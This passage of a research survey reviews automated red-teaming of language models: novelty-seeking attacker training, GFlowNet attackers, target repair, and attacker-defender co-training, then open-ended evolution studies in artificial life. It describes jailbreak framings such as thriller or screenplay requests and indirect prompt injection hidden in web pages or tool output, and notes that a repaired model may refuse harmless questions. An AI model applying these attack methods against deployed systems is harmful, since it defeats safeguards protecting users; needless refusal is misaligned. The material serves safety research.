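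Zhao and colleagues then trained each controller on one method's scenes and tested it on held-out scenes from every method, which is close to the test for a new failure class. For π0.5, success on the diverse search's held-out scenes rose from 38% to 82% after training on that search's own scenes, and to 70% after training on the failure-only search's scenes. Training without any of the diverse search's scenes therefore produced about three-quarters of the improvement, so most of those failures were probably not new in kind. Some of the failures behind the remaining quarter may have separate causes. The results for the other two controllers are less informative, because training on the failure-only search's scenes did little or nothing to improve success on that search's own held-out scenes.

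### Grouping by similarity

Shelar and Desell's speciation experiments had no grid, but they show how strongly the groups depend on the designers' choices. To set up their main searches, Shelar and Desell pooled 3,139 prompts from five preliminary searches and sorted this fixed set with both of their similarity measures. One measure compared embeddings, which represent meaning as numbers, and the other assessed whether one prompt implied another. They formed groups either around a leading prompt or by linking similar prompts into chains, whose two ends may have little in common.

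When Shelar and Desell grouped prompts with chains, 1.7% were off-topic for their group if they measured similarity with embeddings, and 80.6% if they used implication. With leaders, the figures were 0.14% and 6.6%. Implication put more off-topic prompts in groups with both methods, but the increase in percentage points was much larger with chains.

The threshold for calling two prompts similar had just as large an effect. With embeddings and chains, a threshold of 0.10 produced 167 groups. A threshold of 0.20 produced 20 groups, one of which held 96% of the grouped prompts, and 0.30 produced a single group. The number of kinds of attack counted in the same prompts therefore depended on the threshold the designer picked.

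In Shelar and Desell's main searches, which started from 50 seed prompts, the best prompts became less diverse under every measure and grouping rule they used. The median number of groups at the end ranged from 2 to 89 across configurations, and the configuration with a median of 2 groups tied for the highest median score. The searches still relied on one predefined category, because they maximized OpenAI's moderation score for illicit content.

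Embeddings and chains gave the best combination of high scores and variety. The 21 groups whose best prompt scored above 0.9 covered 20 topics. Under implication and chains, 70 ungrouped prompts scored above 0.9, but they covered only seven topics, and 34 of them traced back to one seed about attacking databases. Shelar and Desell based their topic labels largely on the seeds, however, so these counts mainly measure how much of the seeds' variety survived and are weak evidence about whether the search went beyond it.

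Past-tense questions would probably go unnoticed here too. A question about how people did something means nearly the same as a question about how to do it, so embeddings would tend to put both in one group. Shelar and Desell caution that a model won't necessarily treat two prompts differently just because their texts differ.

### What hand-chosen axes do well

A developer can act more easily on a cell labelled "fraud, role play" than on an unnamed direction in a robot controller's activations. Fixed axes also let developers put several models, or successive versions of one model, on the same map, as Munshi and colleagues did. Axes learned from one model's activations may have no counterpart in another model.

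Choosing categories also directs a search to areas it would otherwise miss. Rainbow Teaming picks cells in advance partly for this reason. When Wang and colleagues named the cell's category and style in the attacker's instructions during preliminary training, coverage rose from 60% to 75% on Llama 3.1 8B, from 69% to 83% on Gemma 2 9B and from 73% to 82% on Qwen2.5 7B.

Familiar axes can still reveal unexpected patterns. On Munshi and colleagues' map, GPT-OSS-20B failed most in two separate bands of the authority scale, at about 0.25 to 0.35 and 0.65 to 0.85, with safer areas in between, rather than becoming steadily more compliant as users claimed more authority. Part of this pattern may come from the model that assigned the scores, since language models often favour round numbers. If the bands are real, they could point to separate thresholds in how GPT-OSS-20B recognizes authority, which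 testing "claims authority" as a single style would not have revealed.

Designers can also use several sets of categories in case one turns out to be a poor choice. *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (2026) notes that it is easy to think of a descriptor that seems relevant but much harder to find one that leads to useful diversity. Its method files each solution in several grids with different axes. A red-teaming archive could likewise sort the same prompts by style, length and grammatical form in separate grids, so that a past-tense question displaced from one grid might remain in another.

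### Which axes leave room for a new failure class

A fixed list of categories with no "none of these" option leaves the least room for new kinds of attack. The archive can store such an attack only under a wrong label, where it competes with attacks that have a different cause. An easy improvement would be to let the judge reject every label, and to save all the successful prompts that fit none of them so that people can inspect them. The list would still guide the search, and the saved prompts would show where it was incomplete.

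Learned axes limit the search less, provided that it recalculates them and keeps rare attacks long enough to influence them. Axes learned from the text of prompts will mostly separate topics and wording, and may miss small changes, such as a shift of tense. Responses and internal activations seem more promising, because an attack that avoids a refusal for a new reason may produce a different pattern in them. However, Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that even these axes mostly turn up more failures of known kinds.

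A failure's class depends on which fixes work on it, and none of these descriptors measures that. A search could measure it directly by training a lightweight filter on the attacks already in the archive and recording whether each new attack gets past the filter. If the filter had been trained only on present-tense requests and failed to block past-tense ones, the past-tense requests would stand out. The search should record this result but not reward it, so that attacks do not become tuned to the filter.

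## Attacker models trained to seek novelty

Designers can train the attacker model to write varied prompts instead of relying on an archive outside the model for variety. This removes the need for a grid of categories, but designers still have to define what counts as different. Most novelty rewards compare the text of a new prompt with the text of earlier ones.

### Why reinforcement learning narrows an attacker

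An attacker rewarded only for success can narrow its range of questions even if several kinds work equally well. Suppose it generates questions of kinds A and B equally often, and each draws a failure 40% of the time. In one batch, A happens to succeed more often, so the update makes A more likely. Nothing in the reward restores an even split, so chance shifts like this can add up until the attacker rarely generates B and gets almost no evidence that B works.

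Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, point to a second problem. Neither the reward for a failure nor the penalty for drifting from the starting model depends on what the attacker has already asked, so an attacker can keep picking at random from a few old prompts without lowering its reward. Their solution is to make the reward also depend on the attacker's earlier prompts.

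### The curiosity objective, term by term

The attacker π receives a text *z*, such as a sample of ordinary instructions, and writes a prompt *x*. The target model replies with *y*. Training maximizes the average value of:

*R*(*y*) − β × D(π, π_ref) − λ_E × log π(*x*|*z*) + λ₁ × *B*₁(*x*) + λ₂ × *B*₂(*x*)

- The failure reward, *R*(*y*), is a classifier's estimate of the probability that the reply is toxic.
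- The drift penalty, β × D, is the one Perez and colleagues used. It keeps the prompts close to natural language by keeping the attacker close to the reference model π_ref, a copy of the attacker before training.
- The entropy bonus, −log π(*x*|*z*), is larger for prompts that the attacker was unlikely to write. A prompt with probability 0.5 earns 0.69 × λ_E, and one with probability 0.01 earns 4.6 × λ_E. This encourages randomness but ignores history.
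- The novelty rewards, *B*₁ and *B*₂, compare the prompt with every prompt generated so far in training. *B*₁ is a negative self-BLEU score, so it penalizes shared word sequences. *B*₂ penalizes similar meaning, using embeddings.

*B*₂ adds up the cosine similarities between the new prompt's embedding and those of all earlier prompts, then reverses the sign. Cosine similarity is 1 for two embeddings that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Suppose there are ten earlier prompts, nine with the embedding (1, 0, 0) and one with (0, 1, 0). A new prompt at (1, 0, 0) gets a novelty reward of −9, one at (0, 1, 0) gets −1, and one at (0, 0, 1), unlike any earlier prompt, gets 0.

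If λ₂ is 0.05, the new kind of prompt has an advantage of 0.45 over another copy of the nine. Other terms being equal, a new prompt with a 50% chance of a toxic reply scores higher (0.5) than an old one with a 90% chance (0.9 − 0.45 = 0.45). The penalty on the old prompt grows each time the attacker repeats it.

### What the curious attacker found

Hong and colleagues trained a small model, the 137-million-parameter GPT-2, as the attacker. In one task it added a few words to the opening of a film review, and another copy of GPT-2 continued the text. In the other task it wrote instructions for two models trained to follow them. On the film reviews, the novelty-seeking attacker drew about as many toxic replies as one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, but its prompts were much more varied. On the instructions, its prompts were more varied and also drew more toxic replies, presumably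 because effective prompts were harder to find there and exploration helped.

Simpler remedies worked less well than the novelty rewards. A heavier drift penalty increased variety but made the attacks less effective. Sampling the attacker's words more randomly increased variety, but by much less than the novelty rewards did. The entropy bonus alone barely affected how many word sequences the prompts shared. Rewarding variety in the target's replies didn't produce equally varied prompts, since an attacker can reuse old prompts that draw different replies.

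The most striking result came from attacking Llama 2 7B Chat, which Meta had trained to avoid toxic output. Published tests with a standard set of prompts had found no toxic replies, but the attacker trained to seek novelty found 196 prompts that drew replies the classifier labeled toxic. However, the four example prompts in the body of the paper are harmless questions. When asked about playing college football, Llama 2 replied that college football was not a real activity, and the classifier put the probability of toxicity at 51%. It gave 85% to a reply claiming that children cannot support their parents in any way.

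These replies are bad, but they are absurd refusals rather than hate speech. The search had arguably found a kind of failure it wasn't set up to look for, and the judge had mislabeled it as hate speech. Four examples can't establish how many of the 196 were like this, but a later test gives some reason for doubt. In *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained a novelty-seeking attacker against the same model with a different judge, Llama Guard, and none of its prompts scored above 0.2.

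### Harm as a threshold

Curiosity-driven training still gives a higher reward for a reply scored 0.96 for harm than for one scored 0.83, though a developer would want to fix both. *DiveR-CT*, by Zhao and colleagues, instead trains the attacker to maximize novelty while keeping its average harm score above a chosen threshold and its prompts readable. The program raises the weight on harm when the average is too low and reduces it once the average is high enough. Success rates were close to the thresholds, at 49%, 69% and 87% for thresholds of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.

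DiveR-CT also changes the reward for novelty in meaning, comparing each prompt only with its 16 nearest neighbours, because comparing it with the whole history lets an attacker keep repeating an outlier. If the earlier example is scaled up to 1,000 prompts, 900 of one kind and 100 of another, and the reward uses the average similarity to all of them instead of the sum, the 101st copy of the rarer kind gets −0.1, nearly as good as the 0 for a completely new prompt. With only the 16 nearest neighbours, that copy gets −1 and the new prompt still gets 0.

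With GPT-2 trained to follow instructions as the target and success rates of about 87%, DiveR-CT scored 0.75 on diversity of wording, compared with 0.57 for the curiosity method and 0.04 for plain reinforcement learning. The gain in average distance between embeddings was much smaller, at 0.38 compared with 0.36 for the curiosity method, but a second embedding-based measure was about 45% higher. When the two methods had similar success rates in training, more of DiveR-CT's attacks also succeeded against a classifier not used in training. Easing the pressure to maximize harm therefore seems to make the attacker exploit the training classifier's quirks less.

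After Zhao and colleagues replaced their hate-speech classifier with Llama Guard 2, which covers more topics, the DiveR-CT attacker began to write prompts about cybersecurity. Attackers trained with the same new classifier using the curiosity method or plain reinforcement learning did not. So the novelty-seeking reward helped the attacker reach what looks like a new category, but only after people had installed a classifier that recognized it.

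### Choosing the goals first

In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI first collected many goals for an attacker, then trained it to reach whichever goal it was given.

For one task, the goals came from a language model that was given a couple of examples and asked for 200 more, as different as possible. For the other, a language model converted attacks that human red-teamers had written for Anthropic into pairs of a goal and a yes-or-no criterion for judging whether a response met that goal. The attacks in these lists hardly ever worked, but they only needed to be varied.

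In the second step, the attacker's reward for each attempt is a product:

success × similarity to the goal's example × difference from earlier attempts × brevity

The second factor applies only to the first attempt at a goal, and the third only to later attempts. Because the factors are multiplied, an attacker cannot make up for neglecting one by doing well on another. The length penalty was necessary because attackers had learned to look diverse by padding their prompts with arbitrary text.

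The third factor rewards the attacker for varying its style. Without it, an attacker might use the same trick for every goal, such as asking for a satirical newspaper column about each crime on its list. In training, Beutel and colleagues let the attacker make five attempts per goal, each time seeing its earlier attempts. To compare attempts by style, the program finds the directions in embedding space that the goals' examples span, and subtracts the part of each attack's embedding that lies along them. The reward is 1 minus the greatest similarity between what remains of the new attempt's embedding and what remains of any earlier one's. If the closest earlier attempt has a similarity of 0.9, the reward before rescaling is 0.1.

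They tested attackers about the size of GPT-3.5 against GPT-4 Turbo. The table gives results for prompts meant to draw unsafe responses, averaged over ten attempts per goal. OpenAI's moderation classifier labeled responses as harmful or not, while the last column uses each goal's own criterion.

| Attacker | Diversity | Style diversity | Harmful responses | Reached its goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
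| Prompted, without further training | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1% | – |
| Reinforcement learning on harm alone | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% | 0% |
| Curiosity-driven | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69% | 1% |
| Given goals, trained on single attempts | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89% | 15% |
| Given goals, trained on repeated attempts | 0.15 | 0.38 | 86% | 3% |
| The same, rewarded for new styles | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% | 3% |

Repeated attempts and the style reward clearly produced more varied attacks, but the results in the last column are much less encouraging. Success in training was the average of the moderation score and the goal's criterion, and the attackers largely ignored the criterion because harm of any kind was easier to achieve. As a result, the attacks on the target reflected little of the variety in the list of goals. Results for the curiosity method varied widely between runs, and Beutel and colleagues describe its attacks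 as "fairly uniform to the human eye", even when the diversity scores were good.

The approach worked better for indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or tool output that the target reads while doing another task. The goal's criterion was the only measure of success, so the attacker couldn't swap one goal for another. Trained attackers succeeded 32% to 42% of the time, compared with 2% for the untrained one, and their prompts were almost as diverse (0.20 to 0.21, compared with 0.23). The attacker added ways of reaching the goals, but the diversity came mainly from the list of goals itself, which a language model had written by extending a few human examples.

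### Sampling in proportion to reward

Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, replace the aim of maximizing reward with that of sampling each prompt in proportion to its reward. If questions A, B and C have rewards of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, the attacker should ask them 44%, 33% and 22% of the time. Lee and colleagues trained an attacker in this way by minimizing:

(log *Z* + log *p*(*x*) − log *R*(*x*))²

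Here *p*(*x*) is the probability that the attacker writes prompt *x*, and *Z* is a learned estimate of the total reward of all prompts, which is 0.9 in the example. The loss is zero when *p*(*x*) = *R*(*x*)/*Z*. If the attacker writes A 90% of the time, the loss for A is (log(0.9 × 0.9/0.4))², or about 0.5, and writing A less often reduces it.

Proportional sampling doesn't guarantee variety, because the designer decides how sharply the reward distinguishes good prompts from better ones. Lee and colleagues raise the judge's score to the power 1/β and multiply it by a term that favours natural language. If β = 0.1 and we ignore the language term, scores of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 give A 95% of the questions, B 5% and C 0.1%. In *Active Attacks*, Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) write the ideal distribution in the same form as the optimum for reinforcement learning with a drift penalty. The practical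 advantage of a GFlowNet is that it can learn from stored prompts, including ones the current attacker would seldom write.

Choosing β was difficult, so Lee and colleagues added a second stage. They saved every sufficiently toxic and natural prompt found during training, then trained the original attacker to imitate them all, giving each equal weight. Against Gemma 2B, this raised the success rate from 12% to 85%. Plain reinforcement learning reached 98% by writing almost the same prompt every time, and that prompt worked on only one of ten other models. The two-stage attacker's prompts worked on all ten, at rates from 23% to 77%. Prompts from an attacker trained against Llama 2 succeeded 65% of the time on GPT-4o.

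*Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (2025) builds on the same code but has several copies of the attacker generate prompts while another process learns from a large store of them. A smaller store and more emphasis on recent prompts raised rewards but reduced diversity, so the trade-off remained. In *Stable-GFlowNet*, Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the remaining mode collapse to poor estimates of *Z* and remove the need to estimate it by comparing prompts in pairs. In the example, the attacker only has to learn to ask A 4/3 as often as B. They also ignore pairs whose rewards differ too little to distinguish from noise, and reject gibberish that the judge scores as toxic. Their count of unique attacks rose from 17 to 134, with a success rate of 92%.

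### Repairing the target during the search

Yun and colleagues found that GFlowNet attackers still concentrated on easy topics. One repeatedly asked how to find somebody's home address. To counter this, they periodically fine-tuned the target model to refuse the attacks found so far and reset the attacker to its original state. Old attacks then earned little reward, so the attacker had to find new ones. Diversity levelled off after about five rounds, and fine-tuning the target added only 6% to the training time.

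This procedure comes close to the test for a new failure class, since it measures which attacks get past a fix for the known ones. Yun and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of a target on attacks from an ordinary GFlowNet and another on attacks from their own method, then tested each copy against the other method's attacks. About 31% of the new method's attacks got past the first copy, while 0.07% of the GFlowNet's attacks got past the second. The new method's attackers had never trained against the first copy, though they had trained against targets repaired in a similar way.

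Some of the new attacks therefore probably exploit weaknesses that the ordinary GFlowNet had missed. But the examples concern violence, hate and privacy, which are all categories in Llama Guard 2, the judge that supplied the reward, so the people who built the judge already knew about these kinds of harm. The fix may also have made the model refuse harmless questions, because some of the printed attacks are questions that an honest user could ask, such as whether it is wrong to dislike people of another race. The repaired model kept its scores on six general benchmarks, but none of them measures how often it refuses such questions.

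### Training attacker and defender together

*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that continuously training both the attacker and the target pushed the attacker away from new attacks, although it might be expected to encourage them even more than repairing the target does. The paper's method, AdvGRPO, was developed at Microsoft and alternates between updating an attacker and updating a defender. It uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the attacker writes several attacks for one harmful objective and the program compares each reward with the group's average. Suppose six of eight attacks use a thriller-novel framing and succeed, while two use other framings and fail. Once the differences from the average are divided by the standard deviation, each success counts as +0.58 and each failure as −1.73. The update therefore favours the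 thriller framing and discourages the others, even if they might have worked with a little more training.

The attackers succeeded up to 91% of the time against GPT-4.1 over several turns, but they converged on a narrow set of framings. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two remedies on single-turn attackers. The first was a bonus for randomness in the first five tokens, where an attack usually sets up its strategy. It reduced self-BLEU, a measure of overlap between attacks, from 0.42 to 0.30, but also reduced the success rate from 84% to 73%. The attacker now presented the same harmful request as part of a documentary, screenplay or training course as well as a thriller. The second remedy rebalanced the training updates to keep randomness steady, but thrillers remained the dominant framing.

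These single-turn attackers faced a fixed GPT-4.1, so the narrowing can occur without a defender that trains alongside the attacker. When the defender does train, the narrowing may weaken it. After joint training with the larger of two attackers, the defender's failure rate fell from 19% to 5% on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, but only from 39% to 24% on a collection of human-written jailbreaks. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the defender had seen too few kinds of attack.

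The attacks may have narrowed because the attacker's instructions described a strategy and the attacker was rewarded for following it. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), also from Microsoft, repeated the experiment without describing a strategy, using a success-only reward and a different defender, Phi-4-mini. In each of three runs, the attacker received 24 updates and the defender 12. At each checkpoint, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 harmful behaviours. The paper measured spread as the average embedding distance between attacks on the same behaviour, divided by the untrained attacker's figure.

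| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final spread (untrained attacker = 1) | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Final spread, comparing attacks of similar length | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Success rate before training | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Success rate after training | 85% | 58% | 77% |

The success rates are for one attack per behaviour against the unrepaired defender, so they measure only the attacker's progress. They rose by 58 to 81 percentage points, while the spread fell by more than a third. Part of the fall occurred because the attacks got longer, and longer attacks tend to have more similar embeddings, but most of it remained after adjusting for length.

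Spread rose before it fell. In Run 1 it rose to 1.41 after one update and stayed above 1 for eight updates, and in Run 2 it reached 1.66 after the second update. Perhaps the attackers tried a wider range of approaches before they found one that worked reliably. A developer who checked diversity only early in training could conclude that it was increasing.

The kinds of attack changed too. None of the untrained attackers' 20 successes used fictional or hypothetical framing, but 63% of successes late in training did. An automatic labeller assigned these categories. The share at the end was 79% in Run 1 but 32% in Run 3, where three other kinds of attack remained common. Tava decided when to stop after seeing interim results, which makes the reported confidence intervals somewhat optimistic. The experiment confirms that an attacker rewarded only for success can narrow its range of attacks during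 joint training. It had no comparison with a fixed defender, and it did not test whether a novelty reward would have prevented the narrowing.

### New failure classes or wider wording

Most of the evidence that novelty rewards work is that they increase the distance between prompts, which is close to what they are designed to reward. That distance may be a poor measure of whether the prompts expose new weaknesses. For example, both of the curiosity method's novelty rewards would count a past-tense request as a near-copy of the present-tense one, even if the change of tense exposed a new weakness.

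A better way to compare the methods is to train targets on each method's attacks and measure how well they resist attacks afterward. If a novelty-seeking attacker finds weaknesses that a plain one misses, a target trained on its attacks should resist more attacks from other sources. Yun and colleagues fine-tuned four small models on 1,024 attacks from each of several methods, then tested them on prompts from all the methods. Before fine-tuning, the models resisted 40% of attacks on average. Training on attacks from plain reinforcement learning raised this to 81%, and adding a novelty reward to the attacker raised it to 83%, a difference well within the variation between runs. Training on GFlowNet attacks raised it to 91%, and training on attacks found while repeatedly repairing the target raised it to 99.7%.

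This isn't a clean test of the novelty reward, because the first two methods also used different learning algorithms and the reward compared only embeddings. Zhao and colleagues got a more favourable result in *DiveR-CT*. A small model resisted three outside collections of attacks better after fine-tuning on the curiosity method's attacks than on plain reinforcement learning's, and better still after fine-tuning on DiveR-CT's. But plain reinforcement learning had produced hardly any variety in that experiment, so a wider range of wordings and known topics could be enough to explain the gain.

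Novelty rewards seem to produce mostly new wordings and new combinations. None of these experiments isolated a new failure class and traced it to the reward. Bullwinkel and colleagues propose rewarding new strategies directly. Beutel and colleagues' style reward is a step in that direction, but neither group checked whether different styles needed different fixes.

Repairing the target has produced the best evidence of new weaknesses so far. The next step would be to find out which of the 31% of attacks that got past the GFlowNet-based fix share a cause. For example, testers could train a further fix on the hate-speech attacks alone and see whether it also stopped the attacks about privacy and violence.

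## Whether open-ended search keeps producing novelty: evidence from artificial life

Archives and novelty rewards make a search more varied, but the red-teaming experiments so far are too short to show whether it would keep finding new kinds of failure. Researchers in artificial life, who build simulations that imitate living systems, have tried for decades to build open-ended search, meaning search that keeps producing new kinds of results without a fixed final goal. Their model is life on Earth, which has produced new forms for about four billion years.

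### Tierra and Avida

Tom Ray's Tierra, from the early 1990s, is a population of small computer programs that copy themselves. Copying errors create variants, and the programs compete for processor time. A program succeeds by leaving more copies, not by scoring well on an outside measure. Parasites evolved, as did programs that reproduce by stealing processor time from others. Avida is a similar system inspired by Tierra.

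Standish (2002), in *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, reports that both systems produced a rich variety of programs at first and then petered out. Standish also measured whether Tierra's programs became more complex, estimating complexity by how much of a program has to stay the same for it to interact with other programs in the same way. Length is a poor measure of complexity because a program can contain instructions that do nothing.

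Over a run of 6 billion instructions, programs grew from 80 to as many as 526 instructions long but did not become more complex. An 80-instruction program present at the start had a complexity of about 70 instructions, the highest among the 26 kinds of program that Standish compared. The nine kinds that appeared after the first 2.4 billion instructions had complexities between 26 and 44. Standish cautions that this was not an especially long run.

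The usual explanation is that the programs quickly exhaust the possibilities of a simple environment. In Avida, complexity rose when researchers rewarded programs with extra processor time for completing a series of arithmetic tasks. A richer environment can therefore restart growth, but here people had to supply it. Maley (1999), in *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution*, adds that most of Tierra's later innovations drove earlier species extinct, so new kinds of program mostly replaced old ones instead of adding to them.

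### Measuring whether evolution keeps inventing

A program that generates random strings always has something new to show, so a test of open-endedness has to separate useful innovations from accidents. Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, do this by measuring how long innovations last. They track components, which can be genes, whole genomes or groups of species. A component's activity is the number of time steps for which it has existed, or zero once it is extinct. Three statistics follow from this:

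- Diversity is the number of components present.
- Cumulative activity is the sum of their activities. Dividing it by diversity gives the mean activity.
- New activity counts only components that have recently lasted long enough for luck to be an unlikely explanation. It is the sum of their activities divided by diversity.

To find out how long a component can last by luck, Bedau and colleagues run a control called a neutral shadow. Each time an organism is born or dies in the real run, one is born or dies in the shadow, and the mutation rate is the same. But which organisms reproduce or die in the shadow is random, so a component's usefulness has no effect on how long it lasts there.

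Suppose that after 10 steps the real run contains three genes, aged 10, 4 and 1. Diversity is 3, cumulative activity is 15 and mean activity is 5. The shadow contains four genes, aged 3, 2, 2 and 1, so its mean activity is 2. The difference of 3 is the part that selection seems to explain. No gene in the shadow is older than 3, so we might count genes aged 4 to 6 as newly useful. Only the gene aged 4 is in that range, so new activity is 4 divided by the diversity of 3, or about 1.3.

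Now suppose the same three genes survive for another 10 steps and no new genes appear. Mean activity rises to 15 because the old genes persist, but new activity falls to zero.

After correcting for the shadow, Bedau and colleagues sort long runs into three classes. They call a quantity unbounded only if its highest value keeps growing at least in proportion to time.

| Class | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity | Examples |
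|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: no adaptive evolution | Bounded | Zero | Zero | Shadow runs; Echo with extreme mutation rates |
| 2: bounded | Bounded | Positive | Bounded | Echo with moderate mutation rates and frequent interaction |
| 3: unbounded | Unbounded | Positive | Bounded | The fossil record |

Echo, John Holland's simulation of agents that fight, trade and mate, never reached class 3 under any settings that Bedau and colleagues tried, and they suspected that no existing artificial system would. Two sets of fossil data did reach it, one covering 7,111 families of organisms and the other 3,358 families of marine animals. This comparison is less rigorous because nobody can run a shadow of life on Earth, so Bedau and colleagues assumed that any family that left fossils was well adapted. Recent rocks also yield more fossils than old ones, which exaggerates the growth in diversity.

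The statistics cover only the kinds of component that researchers specified beforehand, as Packard, Bedau and colleagues (2019) point out in *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution*, and red-teaming archives have the same weakness. For example, statistics on types of cell would not directly register the first multicellular animal. Bedau and colleagues expected such a large change to show up indirectly, as a burst of new cell types.

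### Toy models that pass

Maley built a series of very simple models to find out what it takes to reach class 3. In one of them, parasites live on a 256 × 256 grid of hosts. Each parasite species is a string of 32 bits, and each host has a fixed string. The more of a parasite's bits match its host's, the fitter it is. Parasites mutate as they spread, and can displace equally or less fit neighbours. Maley stopped the model when half the grid was full. Until then, diversity and mean activity kept growing, and new activity stayed positive.

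Maley put the model in the same class as life on Earth, but wrote that "no one would be satisfied" with it as an example of open-ended evolution. The model had filled empty space with strings that matched a set of answers Maley had supplied.

Alastair Channon, whose own system is described next, rejects this result because the model had less new activity than its shadow and because Maley observed it only during its initial growth. The first objection is strong, since Maley had to assume that the two curves would eventually cross. The second is weaker, because every finite system eventually fills up, and Maley argues that life on Earth is still in its growth phase too. Still, the conclusion clearly depends on when observation ends.

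Packard and colleagues describe an even simpler system, built by Hintze, that generates new entities forever. The entities are all different but statistically much the same. A red-teaming program that endlessly rewords one attack would produce similar results.

### Geb, and a stricter test

The best evidence that artificial evolution can avoid stalling comes from Geb, a simulation that Channon (2006) describes in *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents*. Up to 400 agents live on a 20 × 20 grid, where they can move, turn, mate and kill. An agent's genes direct the growth of a small neural network, which takes input from the networks of nearby agents. Geb has no outside measure of fitness. An agent's environment consists mostly of other agents, so it changes as they evolve.

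The first species to dominate turned in tight circles while attacking and mating, and signals from neighbours kept each agent active. The rivals that evolved next responded to those signals, turned towards the circling agents and attacked them.

Channon used Geb's gene-like rules as the components. In a typical run of six million steps, diversity stayed bounded because the world was small, but mean activity kept growing and new activity stayed positive. Channon counts this as class 3, since total activity was unbounded. Geb therefore passed the test differently from the fossil record, by keeping useful genes for longer and longer while still adding new ones.

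Channon then found two faults in the test. The shadow drifts away from the real population over time, which makes it a poor control, and a single gene that never dies out makes the mean activity rise forever. The revised test resets the shadow to match the real population every 1,000 steps, subtracts chance survival gene by gene, and requires the median activity to grow as well. Geb also passed the revised test, in 15 of 20 runs. In the other five, the population almost died out or stopped reproducing.

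Even the median can mislead, because it will rise indefinitely if just over half of the components never change (Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues, 2019, *The MODES Toolbox*). In the three-gene example, two permanent genes would be enough to cause this, whatever happened to the third.

Geb shows that a small, closed world can keep producing useful adaptations for millions of steps. It is harder to judge whether the adaptations become more impressive, because Channon could not work out what the later agents were doing. In *A procedure for testing for Tokyo Type 1 Open-Ended Evolution*, Channon (2024) reports that the largest number of active genes in an agent grows only with the logarithm of the system's size. By this estimate, a world with room for 6.4 quadrillion agents would produce agents with at most about 53 active genes, while a roundworm has about 20,000 protein-coding genes.

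Channon designed both Geb and the revised test, so outside checks matter. Stout and Spector tried to make intuitively lifeless systems pass but failed, which is some reassurance that the revised test isn't trivially easy. As of 2024, Geb was still the only self-contained artificial system to have passed it.

### A simulation that passed only the weaker test

*A speciation simulation that partly passes open-endedness tests* (De Pinho and Sinapayen, 2026) applied Channon's procedure to the Tree of Life Simulation. Its agents live on a 50 × 50 grid, where they eat one another, clone themselves and die. They inherit traits such as speed, lifespan and the ability to detect certain prey. De Pinho and Sinapayen treated each value of a trait, such as a speed of 3, as a component. They ran the simulation 20 times for 2 million steps each.

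The first test requires only that total activity keep growing, with no correction for chance. Total activity kept growing in 8 runs, levelled off in 4 and had no clear trend in the other 8. No run passed the stricter test. New activity was zero most of the time in every run, and total and median activity fell below zero after the correction for chance. On the whole, trait values lasted no longer than they would have with random selection, so the growth in those 8 runs is poor evidence of continuing adaptation.

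De Pinho and Sinapayen classified the curves by eye. They suggest that the simulation might do better if the components were individuals or species. This is plausible, because a successful way of life may depend on a combination of traits, and two quite different species can both have a speed of 3. The number of groups in Shelar and Desell's red-teaming experiments depended on a similar choice.

The 8 runs that passed only the uncorrected test show that rising totals can mislead. A red-teaming program can also report more and more distinct attacks without its selection rule contributing anything. A suitable control would use the same seeds and mutator but choose at random which prompts to keep. If it found new kinds of failure just as quickly, the mutator would be producing the variety.

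### POET and its measure of continuing novelty

Avida's programs became more complex when people gave them harder tasks. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, designed an algorithm that creates the tasks itself. It pairs obstacle courses with simulated two-legged walkers and repeats three steps:

1. It makes altered copies of courses whose walkers are doing well. It discards those that are too easy or too hard for the current walkers, then keeps the ones that differ most from earlier courses.
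2. It trains each walker on its own course.
3. It tests walkers on one another's courses, and replaces a course's walker if another does better there.

The original POET described a course by a few numbers, such as the height of stumps and the width of gaps, and used the same numbers to decide whether a course was new. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) instead generates the terrain with a small neural network that can grow more elaborate during the run. It counts a course as new if the course changes how the walkers rank against one another.

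Suppose three walkers come first, second and third on flat ground and score 0.5, 0 and −0.5. On a course with tall stumps, the order reverses because the slowest walker keeps one leg raised and can step over the stumps. The scores become −0.5, 0 and 0.5, and the distance between the two courses is √(1² + 0² + 1²), or about 1.41. A bumpy course that leaves the original order unchanged has a distance of 0 from flat ground, even if it looks very different.

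Wang and colleagues measure continuing novelty with the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved, or ANNECS. A course counts if it was neither too easy nor too hard for every walker produced up to that point and some walker eventually solved it. The first condition excludes courses that old walkers can already handle, and the second excludes impossible ones.

In the original POET, this count levelled off after about 20,000 iterations. In the enhanced version, it was still rising almost linearly at 60,000, though slightly more slowly after 30,000 because harder courses took longer to solve. These are medians of five runs. The enhanced version differed in several ways, but Wang and colleagues also tested the new measure of novelty on the old type of course, where it produced about the same variety and difficulty as the old measure and used 82% more computation. The richer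 terrain was therefore probably the main reason the count kept rising in the enhanced version.

The stepping stones also mattered. Wang and colleagues took 15 courses that POET had solved and trained new walkers directly on them with a similar amount of computation. Direct training worked on courses from early in the runs but did much worse on later ones, even with POET's own training algorithm. The comparison favours POET because it had already solved every course, but it does show that a search can reach results that a direct attempt misses. Wang and colleagues still expect the count to flatten eventually, because a world of obstacle courses allows only limited variety.

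### Search driven by language models

A language model can make meaningful changes where older evolutionary programs made random ones, so it might be less likely to stop producing novelty. Recent experiments provide only indirect evidence about this.
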